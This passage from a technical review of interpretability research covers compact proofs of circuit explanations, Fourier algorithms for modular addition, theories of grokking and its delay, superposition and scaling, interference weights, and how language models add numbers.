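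In Wu and colleagues' version, a program does this in four steps:

1. It builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. It finds the idealised network's margin, the lead of the correct answer over the best wrong one.
3. It calculates how far the real network's scores could be from the idealised ones.
4. It counts the inputs for which this difference is too small to overturn the margin.

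Suppose the correct answer leads by 5 in the idealised network. If every real score is within 2 of its idealised value, the correct answer still leads by at least 1 in the real network. If the scores could differ by 3, the program can't count that input as correct, even if the real network answers it correctly. A wrong explanation can therefore weaken the guarantee but can't make it false.

An ordinary ablation replaces the unexplained parts of a network with a neutral value, such as zero or an average. Gross and colleagues point out that a proof in effect sets those parts to their worst possible values. A proof is therefore a much harder test for an explanation to pass.

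They tried it on small transformers that return the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The transformers have one attention head and no neuron layer. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, so 22 gets about 12 times as much attention as 20. The head then copies the numbers it attends to, and the largest one dominates the output. All 151 networks they trained work this way, with an average accuracy of 99.92 percent.

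The network has about 16.8 million possible inputs. One proof uses the fact that attention produces a weighted average, so if the network is right on certain simpler inputs, with at most three distinct numbers, it must also be right on the inputs that mix them. The number of cases to check then grows with the cube of the number of possible values instead of the fourth power. Shorter proofs also use the rest of the explanation, for instance by treating all numbers well below the maximum alike and assuming the worst case for them.

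| Proof | Average guaranteed accuracy | Approximate number of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 99.9% | 2⁴⁷ |
| Check inputs with at most three distinct numbers | 95.3% | 2²⁵ |
| Use the full explanation | 70.2% | 2²¹ |
| The same, with a cruder treatment of sums | 34.9% | 2²¹ |

The second proof takes about four million times fewer operations than the first, and its guarantee is less than 5 percentage points weaker. The third takes 16 times fewer operations than the second, but its guarantee is another 25 points weaker. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies in total and found that shorter proofs generally need more understanding of the network and give weaker guarantees.

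The difference between the last two rows comes from how the proof handles two quantities that depend on the same input. Suppose one is 0 when the other is 10, and 10 when the other is 0. Their sum is always 10, but adding their separate minimums gives a lower bound of 0. Gross and colleagues close much of this gap by moving the average effect of the shared input from one quantity to the other before minimising.

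When proofs have the same length, the guaranteed accuracy also depends on the quality of the explanation. The explanation treats attention as depending only on the size of the number attended to. Networks that matched this description more closely tended to have higher guaranteed accuracy.

### Many small errors

The main obstacle to proving an explanation is the part of a network that looks like noise. If 1,000 errors of size 0.01 have random signs, their sum is typically about 0.3. But without information about the signs, a proof must allow for a sum as large as 10.

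The attention scores come from multiplying several matrices together, and the product is very close to the simple form in the explanation. But when Gross and colleagues approximated the individual matrices and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless. They could avoid this by multiplying the matrices out, but that takes more computation.

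They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. If so, better reverse engineering would not be enough to make worst-case proofs work for larger networks, where errors can grow from one component to the next. They suggest settling for guarantees about the typical case instead.

### How many networks the proofs cover

Wu and colleagues applied compact proofs to 100 networks trained on S5, using both their own account and the coset account. In the idealised version of their circuit, the margin is the same for every pair of inputs, so the program can find it by running the idealised network once.

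For 45 of the 100 networks, the proof guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95 percent. The guarantee was close to 100 percent for about half of the networks and 0 percent for about half. The average was 50.4 percent, almost all of it from the 55 networks that matched the account on inspection, which averaged 91.7 percent. The coset account gave a guarantee of 0 percent for every network.

In some of the failures, the neurons did not all use the same direction to assign numbers to the places. These networks also had higher losses and larger weights, which suggests that training had stopped at a poor local minimum. In others, the network lacked neurons for some pairs of places, and Wu and colleagues speculate that these networks approximate the full sum the way Yip and colleagues' transformer approximates an integral. All 100 networks showed both the single representations and the cosets described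 in the earlier papers, so checking only for those patterns would not have revealed these differences.

The coset account's score of zero is weaker evidence than it looks. Stander and colleagues described their account in words, so Wu and colleagues had to decide how to turn it into a program. The account also leaves much unspecified, such as the exact output weights, and a proof has to allow for the worst case wherever an explanation leaves something out. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been harsher than necessary.

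On average, the proof took 0.75 seconds and checking all 14,400 pairs of inputs took 2.20 seconds, so the proof saved little time in practice. The difference should grow with the size of the group, but for networks this small, the proofs are mainly useful for measuring how complete an explanation is.

### Are Clock and Pizza the same after all?

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* proposes a common description of the algorithms for permutations and modular addition, even though addition modulo a prime has no useful cosets and so seems to need a different algorithm. The description is based on the Chinese remainder theorem. According to this theorem, we can identify a number modulo 91 from its remainders modulo 7 and 13, because 91 = 7 × 13 and the factors have no common divisor greater than 1. If the remainders are 3 and 10, the number is 10.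 Each remainder narrows the answer to one coset, and the two cosets share only one number.

A neuron that responds to a single frequency can do something similar. At frequency 11 modulo 66, adding 6 to a number takes it exactly once around the circle, so the neuron responds identically to all numbers with the same remainder modulo 6. These numbers form a coset. Modulo 67, adding 6 falls 5.4 degrees short of a full turn, so the responses are nearly the same. The paper calls a run of numbers spaced 6 apart an *approximate coset*. Each frequency narrows the answer down to an approximate coset, and a few frequencies together identify the answer.

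On this view, the Clock and the Pizza are two ways of carrying out one general procedure. As evidence, the paper reports that in networks of one to four layers, replacing the inputs of first-layer neurons with fitted waves usually left accuracy unchanged. With a modulus of 66, the networks also learned frequencies that produce exact cosets more often than other frequencies.

But the description is so broad that almost any Fourier network would fit it. A wave is positive on one continuous stretch of its circle, so any ReLU neuron that receives a wave is active on an approximate coset. The description therefore doesn't show much about how a network combines its two inputs, which is where the Clock and the Pizza differ. The extension to other groups is a conjecture, and for permutations it relies on Stander and colleagues' coset account.

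A paper from December 2025 examines the difference directly. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, start from the finding that the input to a first-layer neuron is approximately a wave in a plus a wave in b:

cos(wₖa + φ) + cos(wₖb + ψ)

The phases φ and ψ say how far each wave is shifted. If they are equal, we can rewrite the input as

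(cos wₖa + cos wₖb) cos φ − (sin wₖa + sin wₖb) sin φ

The two expressions in brackets are the same for every neuron with this frequency. They are the coordinates of the sum of two points on a circle, which is twice the midpoint used in the Pizza algorithm. Across all pairs of inputs, these sums fill a disc. If the phases are unrelated, the neurons' inputs depend on four numbers instead, the cosine and sine for each of the network's two inputs, and the points form a torus, the surface of a doughnut.

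Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained hundreds of networks to add modulo 59. The phases nearly always matched, whether the networks used equal or ordinary attention. The phase distributions for the two kinds of attention were very similar, although they were still statistically distinguishable. Two coordinates explained more than 99 percent of the variance in the inputs to a group of neurons with the same frequency, and the points formed a disc. The same was true of two networks that Zhong and colleagues had released, supposedly a Pizza and a Clock. A Clock should have produced a circle at this stage, because the position of a + b would already be available.

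According to these results, the Clock and the Pizza are the same at the point where the neurons receive their inputs. This conclusion rests more on the measurements than on the theorem, which assumes that each input is a sum of two separate waves. A network that multiplied its inputs in the attention layer would violate that assumption, so the theorem alone can't rule out a Clock. Zhong and colleagues instead measured how the final scores depend on a − b and respond to changes in each input. Networks that start from the same disc could still differ in these respects because of their attention and later weights.

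The architecture also still affects what a network learns. When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues gave a network without attention the two numbers' vectors side by side instead of adding them, its representation formed a torus, and its activity hardly depended on a − b. They treat the disc as a flattened torus and count both as versions of one representation. Whether the networks learn the same algorithm therefore depends partly on how much detail the definition of "algorithm" includes.

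## Why does training find Fourier features?

The Clock, the Pizza and the disc all describe networks that have finished training. They don't explain why gradient descent reaches Fourier weights, when other weights solve the task too. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, construct an example from neurons that square their input. It uses two neurons for every pair of inputs. For the pair (3, 6), let x be 1 if a = 3 and 0 otherwise, and let y be 1 if b = 6 and 0 otherwise. One neuron receives x + y and the other x − y, and their output weights to the correct answer are ¼ and −¼. Together they contribute

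¼(x + y)² − ¼(x − y)² = xy

which is 1 for this pair and 0 for every other. The whole network is a lookup table. It gets every sum right, and its weights are spread evenly over all frequencies.

A theory therefore has to explain why training leads to waves instead of something like this. Some theorists study the best possible weights, others follow the weights during training, and a more recent approach starts from the training data.

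### The largest margin for a given size of weights

Modulo 71, the lookup table needs 10,082 neurons, while 280 are enough for a Fourier solution. Morwani and colleagues make this comparison precise using the margin, which is the correct answer's smallest lead over any wrong answer across all inputs. Larger weights give a larger margin, so they compare only networks whose weights have the same total size. An earlier theorem shows that if weight decay is very weak, the weights that minimise the usual training loss plus the weight decay penalty have nearly the largest possible margin for their size.

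Their network has one hidden layer, no biases and d neurons that square their inputs. The score of answer c is

Σᵢ (uᵢ(a) + vᵢ(b))² wᵢ(c)

where uᵢ and vᵢ are neuron i's input weights and wᵢ its output weights. They prove that if d is at least 4(P − 1) and the data include all P² pairs, every network with the largest margin has two properties. Each active neuron uses a single frequency, so uᵢ, vᵢ and wᵢ are three cosine waves of equal height, and the phases of the two input waves add up to the phase of the output wave. The network also uses every frequency at least once.

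The proof begins with an easier quantity, the lead averaged over all inputs and all wrong answers. In this average, the terms that depend on only one input cancel, which leaves the product u(a)v(b)w(a + b). By the convolution rule, the average of this product is a sum over frequencies, where each term multiplies the strengths of u, v and w at one frequency. Because each term is a product of three strengths, the sum is larger when the weight is concentrated in fewer frequencies. With a total squared weight of 1, the sum is (1/√3)³, or about 0.19, if all the weight is in one frequency, but only 2 × (1/√6)³, or about 0.14, if it is divided equally between two.

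The average lead can't be smaller than the worst one, so the maximum average lead is an upper limit on the margin. Morwani and colleagues build a network from single-frequency neurons in which the correct answer has the same lead over every wrong answer on every input. Its worst lead equals its average lead, so it reaches the limit, and any other network that reaches it must consist of the same kind of neurons. The theorem needs every frequency because the leads must be equal. In the earlier example modulo 7, the wrong answers all scored −0.5 only after adding the scores from all three frequencies.

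The proof depends on an unusual measure of size, the sum of the cubes of the neurons' lengths. Doubling a neuron's weights multiplies both its contribution and its cubed length by eight, so one large neuron and several small ones can contribute the same amount for the same total size. Under ordinary weight decay, which adds up squares, a single large neuron would have the best average lead but a poor worst-case lead.

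Morwani and colleagues tested the result with gradient descent on all pairs modulo 71. With squaring neurons and the cubic penalty, the network approached the predicted margin, and almost every neuron had a single frequency. With ReLUs and ordinary weight decay, one frequency accounted for about 90 percent of a typical neuron's power. Both networks used all the frequencies about equally. The researchers had to raise the learning rate about a thousandfold to get close to the limit in 40,000 steps, because the gradient shrinks exponentially as the network's predictions become more confident.

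The method also works for some other algebraic tasks. In sparse parity, the input is a list of 1s and −1s, and the network must output the product of a few particular entries. The largest margin requires neurons that give those entries weights of equal size and ignore the rest. For composing permutations of up to five objects, each neuron must use a single irreducible representation, and the network as a whole must use every irreducible representation except the trivial one. That theorem requires 1,190 neurons for five objects, while Chughtai and colleagues' network had 128, so it doesn't conflict with their finding that networks learn only some representations. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) extends the modular addition theorem to sums of more than two numbers, where each extra number quadruples the neurons in the solution.

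All of these theorems describe the best weights and leave open whether gradient descent finds them.

### Frequencies that compete within a neuron

In experiments, *Survival of the Fittest Representation* (2024) tracked the circles in networks' embeddings during training and found that frequencies with a large initial signal and a large initial gradient were more likely to survive. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) predicted the order of learning in a two-layer network with squaring neurons. The inputs were shifted copies of a pattern made from three waves of different strengths, rather than one-hot vectors, and the network learned the strongest wave first and the weakest last. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) derives a similar order for longer sequences of group elements. But a one-hot vector contains every frequency equally, so in ordinary modular addition something other than strength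 in the input must determine which frequencies the network learns.

According to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, from February 2026, the random starting weights determine which frequency each neuron learns. The theory covers a network with one hidden layer of squaring neurons, trained on all pairs of numbers with cross-entropy loss (the average of −log p, where p is the probability given to the correct answer). The two numbers being added share the same input weights. When the weights are very small, the network gives every answer nearly the same probability, and each neuron develops independently. Within a neuron, the frequencies also develop independently, because waves of different frequencies are orthogonal.

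For one frequency in one neuron, let α be the height of the input wave and β the height of the output wave. Squaring doubles the phase of the input wave, so the output wave lines up with it if its phase is also twice the input phase. Let D be the angle by which it misses. The three quantities change at the rates

dα/dt ≈ 2Pαβ cos D

dβ/dt ≈ Pα² cos D

dD/dt ≈ −P(4β + α²/β) sin D

(The paper prints the last equation with a minus sign inside the brackets, but its separate equations for the two phases give a plus.) The first two equations make aligned waves grow, and the larger the waves are, the faster they grow. The third turns misaligned waves towards alignment. A wave more than 90 degrees out of alignment shrinks at first.

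Small differences at the start therefore become large. Suppose two frequencies start with α = β and the same height, but one is perfectly aligned and the other is 90 degrees off. Solving the equations shows that the second grows less than fourfold in the time the first grows a hundredfold. The paper proves that if all frequencies in a neuron start at the same height, the best-aligned one comes to dominate with high probability. It calls this a lottery ticket mechanism because random initialization sets each frequency's chances of dominating.

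While the weights are small, reducing the loss is nearly the same as increasing the average lead from Morwani and colleagues' proof. The earliest training steps therefore already favour the single-frequency neurons found at the end of training.

The experiments used 512 ReLU neurons and P = 23. Every neuron ended up with a single frequency and an output phase twice its input phase, the pattern that Yip and colleagues had found in a transformer, and the network used all 11 frequencies. After training, the researchers replaced the ReLU with other functions. Accuracy stayed at 100 percent with x², x⁴ or the absolute value, but fell to about 4 percent, or chance, with x or x³. The computation therefore needs the even part of the ReLU, the part that stays the same when its input changes sign. Squaring is an even function, which gives some justification for studying squaring neurons. The two don't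 match exactly, because a ReLU also puts small amounts of weight on multiples of the main frequency, which fits the 90 percent that Morwani and colleagues measured.

The same research group extends the theory to finite groups in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026). They prove that a constrained form of gradient descent, starting from random weights, almost surely brings each neuron to a single irreducible representation.

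### Three stages of grokking, revised

To study grokking, *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* trained the ReLU network on 75 percent of the pairs with weight decay, and divided the run into three stages:

- **Memorisation.** All frequencies in a neuron grow, but at different speeds. The network fits the training pairs and reaches about 70 percent test accuracy. It gets this from symmetry, since it treats (a, b) and (b, a) alike, and it fails on pairs where neither order was in the training set.
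- **Fast generalisation.** The leading frequency in each neuron keeps growing while weight decay removes the others, and test loss drops sharply. The weights as a whole still grow.
- **Slow cleanup.** From about step 10,000, the training loss is so low that weight decay dominates. The weights shrink, and test accuracy gradually approaches 100 percent.

In Nanda and colleagues' account, the network memorises without the key frequencies and builds the Fourier algorithm afterwards. In the newer account, the neurons are already partly tuned to single frequencies during memorisation, so the memorised solution is a noisy version of the Fourier one. The cleanup also happens at a different time. In Nanda and colleagues' 2023 transformer, test loss fell suddenly as the total squared weight dropped, but in the newer account most of the improvement comes while the weights are still growing.

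This may be more a difference between networks than a correction. Nanda and colleagues' transformers generalised straight away when trained on 60 percent of the pairs or more, and P = 23 gives only 529 pairs. The growth equations also assume the full set of pairs and no weight decay. They make it plausible that frequencies compete during memorisation, but the evidence for the later two stages is experimental.

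### Deriving the waves from the data

The competition equations describe the weights as sums of waves from the start. *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, from October 2026, instead derives the waves from statistics of the training data. It studies a network with one hidden layer, separate input weights for the two numbers, cross-entropy loss and ordinary weight decay. The activation function must be smooth near zero, like GELU, a rounded version of ReLU.

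When the weights are small, we can expand the gradient into simpler terms. The first terms depend on how well a single input predicts the answer. In modular addition these terms vanish, because every answer is equally likely given a alone. The largest remaining term depends on which b goes with which answer when a is fixed. For a = 3, the answer is always three places after b, which we can write as a matrix that shifts every position by 3. There is one such matrix for each a. Waves are the vectors that all these shifts only rescale, as shown in the earlier section on Fourier analysis. In the basis of waves, the gradient separates into independent equations for each frequency.

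If û, v̂ and ŵ are the strengths of one frequency in a neuron's three sets of weights and their phases are aligned, then

dû/dt ≈ Cv̂ŵ − λû

and similarly for the other two, where λ is the strength of weight decay and C is a constant. If all three strengths equal s, this becomes Cs² − λs, which is positive only when s is above λ/C. Weight decay therefore acts as a threshold. Frequencies that start below it shrink to nothing, and among those above it, the one that grows fastest dominates the neuron.

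The paper tests several consequences:

- The term that produces the waves comes from the curvature of the activation function at zero. The function tanh has none there, and networks that used it generalised poorly, while squaring neurons did well. ReLU networks also succeed, but the derivation doesn't cover them, because a ReLU has a corner at zero.
- In a small network with P = 7, the researchers compared real training with the simplified equations from the same starting weights. About half of the 50 neurons settled on a frequency, and the equations predicted the right one for 93 percent of these. Guessing among three frequencies would be right a third of the time.
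- With P = 113 and a tenth of the training labels replaced by random ones, the result depended on weight decay. Without it, the network memorised everything and failed the test. A moderate amount let it generalise and ignore the false labels, and twice as much stopped it from learning.

The most informative test applies the same reasoning to a different task, bitwise XOR on the numbers 0 to 63. There it predicts the Hadamard basis, whose vectors contain only two values, one the negative of the other. The trained neurons did concentrate on single vectors of this basis. The two dynamical theories are otherwise more similar than they look, since any weights can be written as a sum of waves without assuming that training will favour one of them. The main advantage of starting from the data is that it gives a method for finding the right coordinates in a new task. However, the approximation covers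 only small weights, and the paper doesn't claim that it holds for the whole of training.

### How far the theories are from the first transformer

None of the theories covers a network like the released version of Nanda and colleagues'. That version has a residual stream of width 128 and was trained with a weight decay of 1, according to *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit* (2026).

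| | Morwani and colleagues | *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* | *Probability-Signature Dynamics* | Transformer from 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How inputs reach the neurons | Added | Added | Added | Through learned vectors and attention |
| Activation function | x² | x² | Smooth, curved at zero | ReLU |
| Weight decay | Very weak, cubic | None in the equations | Ordinary | Ordinary, strong |
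| Training pairs | All | All | All, with an error estimate for samples | 30 percent |
| Part of training explained | Best possible end | Start | Start | – |

Attention may be the smaller problem, because Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that even with ordinary attention, each neuron's input is approximately a wave in a plus a wave in b, the form all three theories use.

The number of frequencies is harder to reconcile with the theory. The margin theorem requires all 56 for P = 113, but the transformer used five. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* found that using more frequencies lowers the loss even when the number of neurons is fixed. For P = 23 and 128 neurons of fixed size, the loss was 1.64 with one frequency, 0.029 with four and about 10⁻¹⁴ with all 11. Yet Sager and colleagues report that their networks for P = 31, when trained with backpropagation, needed on average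 only 6.7 of the 15 input frequencies to keep 95 percent of their accuracy, compared with 9.3 when trained with an alternative method. The training method therefore affects how many frequencies a network relies on, so a theory based only on the task or the best weights can't predict this number.

### What sets the length of the delay

Other theories concern when a network generalises. Musat (2025) proves in *The Geometry of Grokking* that, in the limit of a tiny learning rate and tiny weight decay, gradient descent after memorisation approximately minimises the size of the weights while still fitting the training data. This supports Nanda and colleagues' suggestion that weight decay drives the change from a memorising solution to a generalising one. It also suggests a timescale for the change. Weight decay multiplies the weights by about 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate and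 λ is the weight decay coefficient, so shrinking them by a fixed factor takes a number of steps proportional to 1/(ηλ).

*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) refines this estimate by multiplying it by the logarithm of how much the weights have to shrink. The table shows the paper's test on addition modulo 97, with ten runs per row. The last column adjusts the delay for weight decay and shrinkage, and would be constant if the formula were exact.

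| Weight decay | Runs that grokked | Steps until generalisation | Adjusted delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | – | – |
| 0.1 | 10 | 12,700 | 625 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 4,900 | 530 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 3,150 | 447 |
| 1.0 | 10 | 2,100 | 434 |
| 2.0 | 3 | 43,667 | – |

The formula captures most of the trend between 0.1 and 1.0, but the adjusted delay still falls by about 30 percent, and the law does not hold outside this range. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) tested a similar law on one-layer transformers. The predicted exponential decay fitted individual runs well, but its rate with AdamW, a widely used optimiser, was only 0.24 times the rate for plain gradient descent. Kim's *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (2026) solves the late part of training exactly for linear models whose optimiser has momentum, and finds that the delays in modular addition follow the same scaling. All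 these formulas make the delay infinite when λ is zero, so they cannot explain Power and colleagues' run on division, which grokked without weight decay.

*The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) tested the role of the weights by holding their overall size fixed during training. Networks whose weights were held above a critical size still generalised, but later. The delay grew roughly as the 7.5th power of the size, so weights 20 percent larger would make it about four times as long. In a model with attention, the power was about 15. Size can't be the whole explanation, since it hardly changed during the delay in Lin and Wang's parity task. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Progress Measures*, from an analysis of a one-layer transformer, that weight decay alone only spaces the numbers' vectors evenly. Whether this leads to correct answers on new pairs also depends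 on which pairs are in the training set, and a badly chosen set can keep test accuracy below 100 percent permanently.

Generalisation can be delayed without Fourier features, or any new features. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) cites a proof that ridge regression, a linear method with fixed features, can fit its training data early and generalise much later, with a delay that depends on the learning rate and weight decay. A formula can therefore predict when a network will grok without explaining why it learns Fourier features.

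## Which toy results hold in large models?

Researchers know which features are in a toy model's data, but not which are in ordinary text. To test a toy result on a language model, they have to derive a measurable prediction from it, such as how fast the loss falls as models get wider, or look for the same mechanism inside the language model.

### Superposition and the width of a model

The loss of language models follows a power law in model size, so each doubling in size reduces the avoidable part of the loss by about the same percentage. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore derive such a law from superposition.

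"Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling" (Liu et al., 2025) trains a version of the 2022 toy model on features of unequal frequency, where the i-th most common feature is active with probability pᵢ, and uses weight decay to control the amount of superposition. With ordinary weight decay, the network represents roughly as many features as it has dimensions and drops the rarer ones, which the paper calls weak superposition. With weight decay modified to push every feature's vector towards length 1, the network represents all the features, which the paper calls strong superposition.

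Under weak superposition, the loss comes from the dropped features. An active feature's strength is drawn uniformly from 0 to 2, so its square averages 4/3, and the loss is about 4/3 times the sum of pᵢ over the dropped features. Under strong superposition, the loss comes from interference. Many well-spread directions in d dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√d, the value in the Welch bound, so the squared error is proportional to 1/d.

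The two regimes predict very different effects of width on loss for language, where the frequency of the i-th most common word is roughly proportional to 1/i. If 50,000 features have such frequencies, doubling the width from 1,000 to 2,000 reduces the loss by about 18 percent under weak superposition and by half under strong superposition.

In the toy model, the 1/d law held for several quite different frequency distributions. When frequencies fell more steeply than about 1/i^1.5, the loss fell faster than 1/d. The researchers can explain the two extremes, but they found the rule connecting them by experiment and have not derived it.

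They then examined four families of open language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia), with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token, a word or part of a word in the model's vocabulary, as a feature. Its direction came from the matrix that turns the final activations into predictions. The average squared overlap between these directions fell roughly as 1/d. They also fitted the loss with

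L = C/d^γ + L₀

where L₀ covers everything that doesn't depend on size, such as the unpredictability of text. The exponent γ came out at 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted 1. For Chinchilla, another family of models, they inferred 0.88 ± 0.06 from published results.

This toy model of superposition is unusual in predicting a number that language models roughly match. The match counts against weak superposition, which would make the loss fall much more slowly, but it is less specific to the toy model than it looks. Random directions also have an average squared overlap of 1/d, so finding that value in language models shows only that their token directions are well spread out. An earlier theory also predicts this exponent, but attributes it to noise averaging out across parameters that do the same job. Wider models are usually deeper too, and the researchers can't separate the effects of width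 and depth. They suggest that the loss due to limited depth shrinks at a similar rate, and they expect depth to matter more above 70 billion parameters.

Tokens are also an easy case because more than 50,000 of them can't all have orthogonal directions in a few thousand dimensions, so some overlap is unavoidable. The result doesn't establish how many abstract features the middle layers hold.

### Are the neurons of large models polysemantic?

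Superposition was first proposed to explain polysemantic neurons, but newer evidence makes it unclear how common these neurons are. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) recounts an argument by the interpretability company Goodfire that neurons in transformers are "already clean". Goodfire studied mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their neurons for each token. Removing the weakest 92 percent of neuron activations raised the loss by only 2.9 percent. Most neurons had a single role once the researchers grouped the contexts in which they fire, and automatically written explanations helped predict their firing.

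This contrasts sharply with the earlier attempt to explain GPT-2's neurons, which mostly failed. The models and methods differ, so the contrast doesn't show that newer networks are easier to interpret. The pruning result shows that few neurons matter for any one token, but each of those neurons could still have several meanings. Even if each neuron had only one meaning, the residual stream would need superposition to carry every neuron's output separately, because it has far fewer dimensions than the transformer has neurons.

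### Interference between layers

Finding the right features may not be enough to reverse engineer a whole network. In the 2022 toy model, we can think of the original features as one layer and the reconstructed features as the next. Each feature should then connect only to itself, but the network's connections are the entries of WᵀW. With three feature directions 120 degrees apart, each feature has a connection of 1 to itself and −½ to each of the others. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) calls these unwanted connections *interference weights*. They affect the output, but they would be mostly unnecessary in a network with enough dimensions to represent every feature separately.

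The researchers trained a toy network with 100 features, 20 dimensions and q = 0.02. The distribution of its connections resembled one that Anthropic had found in 2023 for the connections between a small language model's Hebrew text feature and the possible next tokens. The researchers then trained a second toy network from a different random start. The useful connections were positive in both networks, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. The 2023 work had shown a similar pattern. The resemblance suggests that language models have interference weights too. However, the researchers chose the settings to produce this resemblance, and stopped training early because fully trained networks looked less like the language model.

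In the 2023 language model, the useful connections of a feature for base64 text overlapped in size with its interference weights, so we can't remove the interference just by ignoring small connections. Olah and colleagues reproduced this overlap with a harder task, in which 128 features share 16 dimensions and the network must compute ReLU(Ax + v) for a random matrix A.

One way to identify interference weights is to build the larger network in which every feature has its own dimension, then train it further to see which connections disappear. Another is to delete each connection and measure the change in loss. Both are impractical for large models because they involve every pair of features. Two layers with 10 million features each have 10¹⁴ possible connections between them. Anthropic already trains dictionaries with tens of millions of features, and its researchers worry they may eventually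 need billions.

The researchers also tested rules that need less compute, such as keeping the connections with the largest average effect. These rules missed many useful connections, but did better when judged by how much of the total reduction in loss they kept.

Using compressed sensing to recover the true connections assumes that each weight in the compressed network is a sum of the weights it replaces, which isn't always true. For example, if two features form an antipodal pair and the next layer has to double both, a single weight of 2 is enough, but the two original weights add up to 4.

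In an informal note, Olah and colleagues say that interference weights "may be the fundamental bottleneck" to understanding a model as a whole. They ask readers to treat all the note's claims with low confidence. They suspect work on alignment can mostly ignore interference weights, but aren't fully convinced. Some researchers suspect these weights are one cause of adversarial examples, and if so, ignoring them would be a mistake in work on robustness.

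### How language models add numbers

Interference is less of a problem when researchers study a single task, and results on addition can be compared directly with those from the toy networks. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) identifies periodic features in the outputs of attention and neuron layers, and presents evidence that the models' predictions depend on them. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) concludes that three mid-sized language models add with the Clock algorithm, representing each number as a point on a generalised helix, which combines a straight line with several circles.

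The sum 36 + 59 shows how this could work. On a circle with period 10, each step is 36 degrees. Only a number's last digit affects its position, so 36 is at 216 degrees and 59 is at 324. The angles add up to 540 degrees, or one full turn plus 180, which is the position of every number ending in 5. On a circle with period 100, each step is 3.6 degrees, and the angles add up to 342 degrees, the position of 95. The table shows the scores of some possible answers, calculated as in the Clock.

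| Answer | 85 | 94 | 95 | 96 | 195 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period 10 | 1 | 0.81 | 1 | 0.81 | 1 |
| Period 100 | 0.81 | 0.998 | 1 | 0.998 | 1 |

The short period separates 95 from its neighbours, and the long one separates it from 85. Neither separates it from 195, which matters because ordinary addition doesn't wrap around. The straight part of the helix can help here because it tracks a number's size. The models could in principle add using the straight part alone, but preliminary results for one of them, GPT-J, suggest that this would be much less accurate because the linear representation is noisy.

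Language models, like the toy networks, combine several frequencies to identify the answer, but their frequencies aren't arbitrary. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) reports that language models often use periods such as 2, 5, 10 and 100, which suit decimal notation. The decimal system removes the symmetry that left each toy network with its own set of frequencies. This may help explain the finding in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) that different language models converge on shared representations of numbers.

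Language models seem to use base 10 even for modular problems. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama uses base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts. For the months, the toy results would suggest a circle with twelve positions. In base 10, finding the month six months after August means computing 8 + 6 = 14 and then converting 14 into February.

Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku describes the mechanism differently. It uses *attribution graphs*, a method that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues introduced in *Circuit Tracing* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025). Researchers train more interpretable components to imitate the model's neuron layers, then trace how the features in these components influence one another on a particular prompt.

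Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) reports that Claude adds two numbers along parallel paths. One path estimates the size of the answer, and the other works out the last digit. The second path contains features that act like entries in a lookup table. One of these features is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and it promotes answers that end in 5.

The two accounts are partly compatible. Separating a number's size from its last digit resembles separating long periods from short ones, and a network can build a detector for "ends in 6" by adding waves whose periods divide 10. But looking up digit pairs in a table is a different algorithm from the Clock, which computes the angle of the sum. The accounts may differ because they describe different models, but the method may also affect the result. Attribution graphs describe activity using a few active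 features at a time, so they may be more likely to reveal separate detectors than continuous waves.

*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* provides evidence against the Clock in at least one model. If a network adds angles on a circle with period 10, its activations should contain the last digit of the sum. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on arithmetic, classifiers could read the last digit of each input, but the last digit of the sum was almost absent. Even after the researchers improved the model's representation of the sum, accuracy collapsed on numbers with more digits. The paper also cites work by Nikankin and colleagues, who found that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" spread over many neurons instead of one general algorithm.

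The evidence that language models represent numbers with waves is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they all use the Clock to add them. The toy networks were a good guide to which representations to look for, but a less reliable guide to the computation.

### Induction heads

The *induction head* is the clearest case of a discovery that carried over from small models to large ones. Elhage and colleagues found it in 2021 in transformers with two layers of attention and no ordinary neurons. An induction head continues a pattern that has already appeared in the text. If a story mentions "Marta Okafor" and later repeats "Marta", the head raises the probability that "Okafor" comes next.

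This takes two attention heads in different layers:

1. A head in the first layer copies information about each word to the position after it. The position of "Okafor" now also carries the information "the previous word was Marta".
2. When "Marta" appears again, the induction head in the second layer searches for positions that carry this information. It finds "Okafor" and copies it into the prediction.

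The mechanism doesn't depend on what the words mean, so it also works on random sequences the model has never seen. A single layer can't implement it in the same way, because the second step uses the output of the first.

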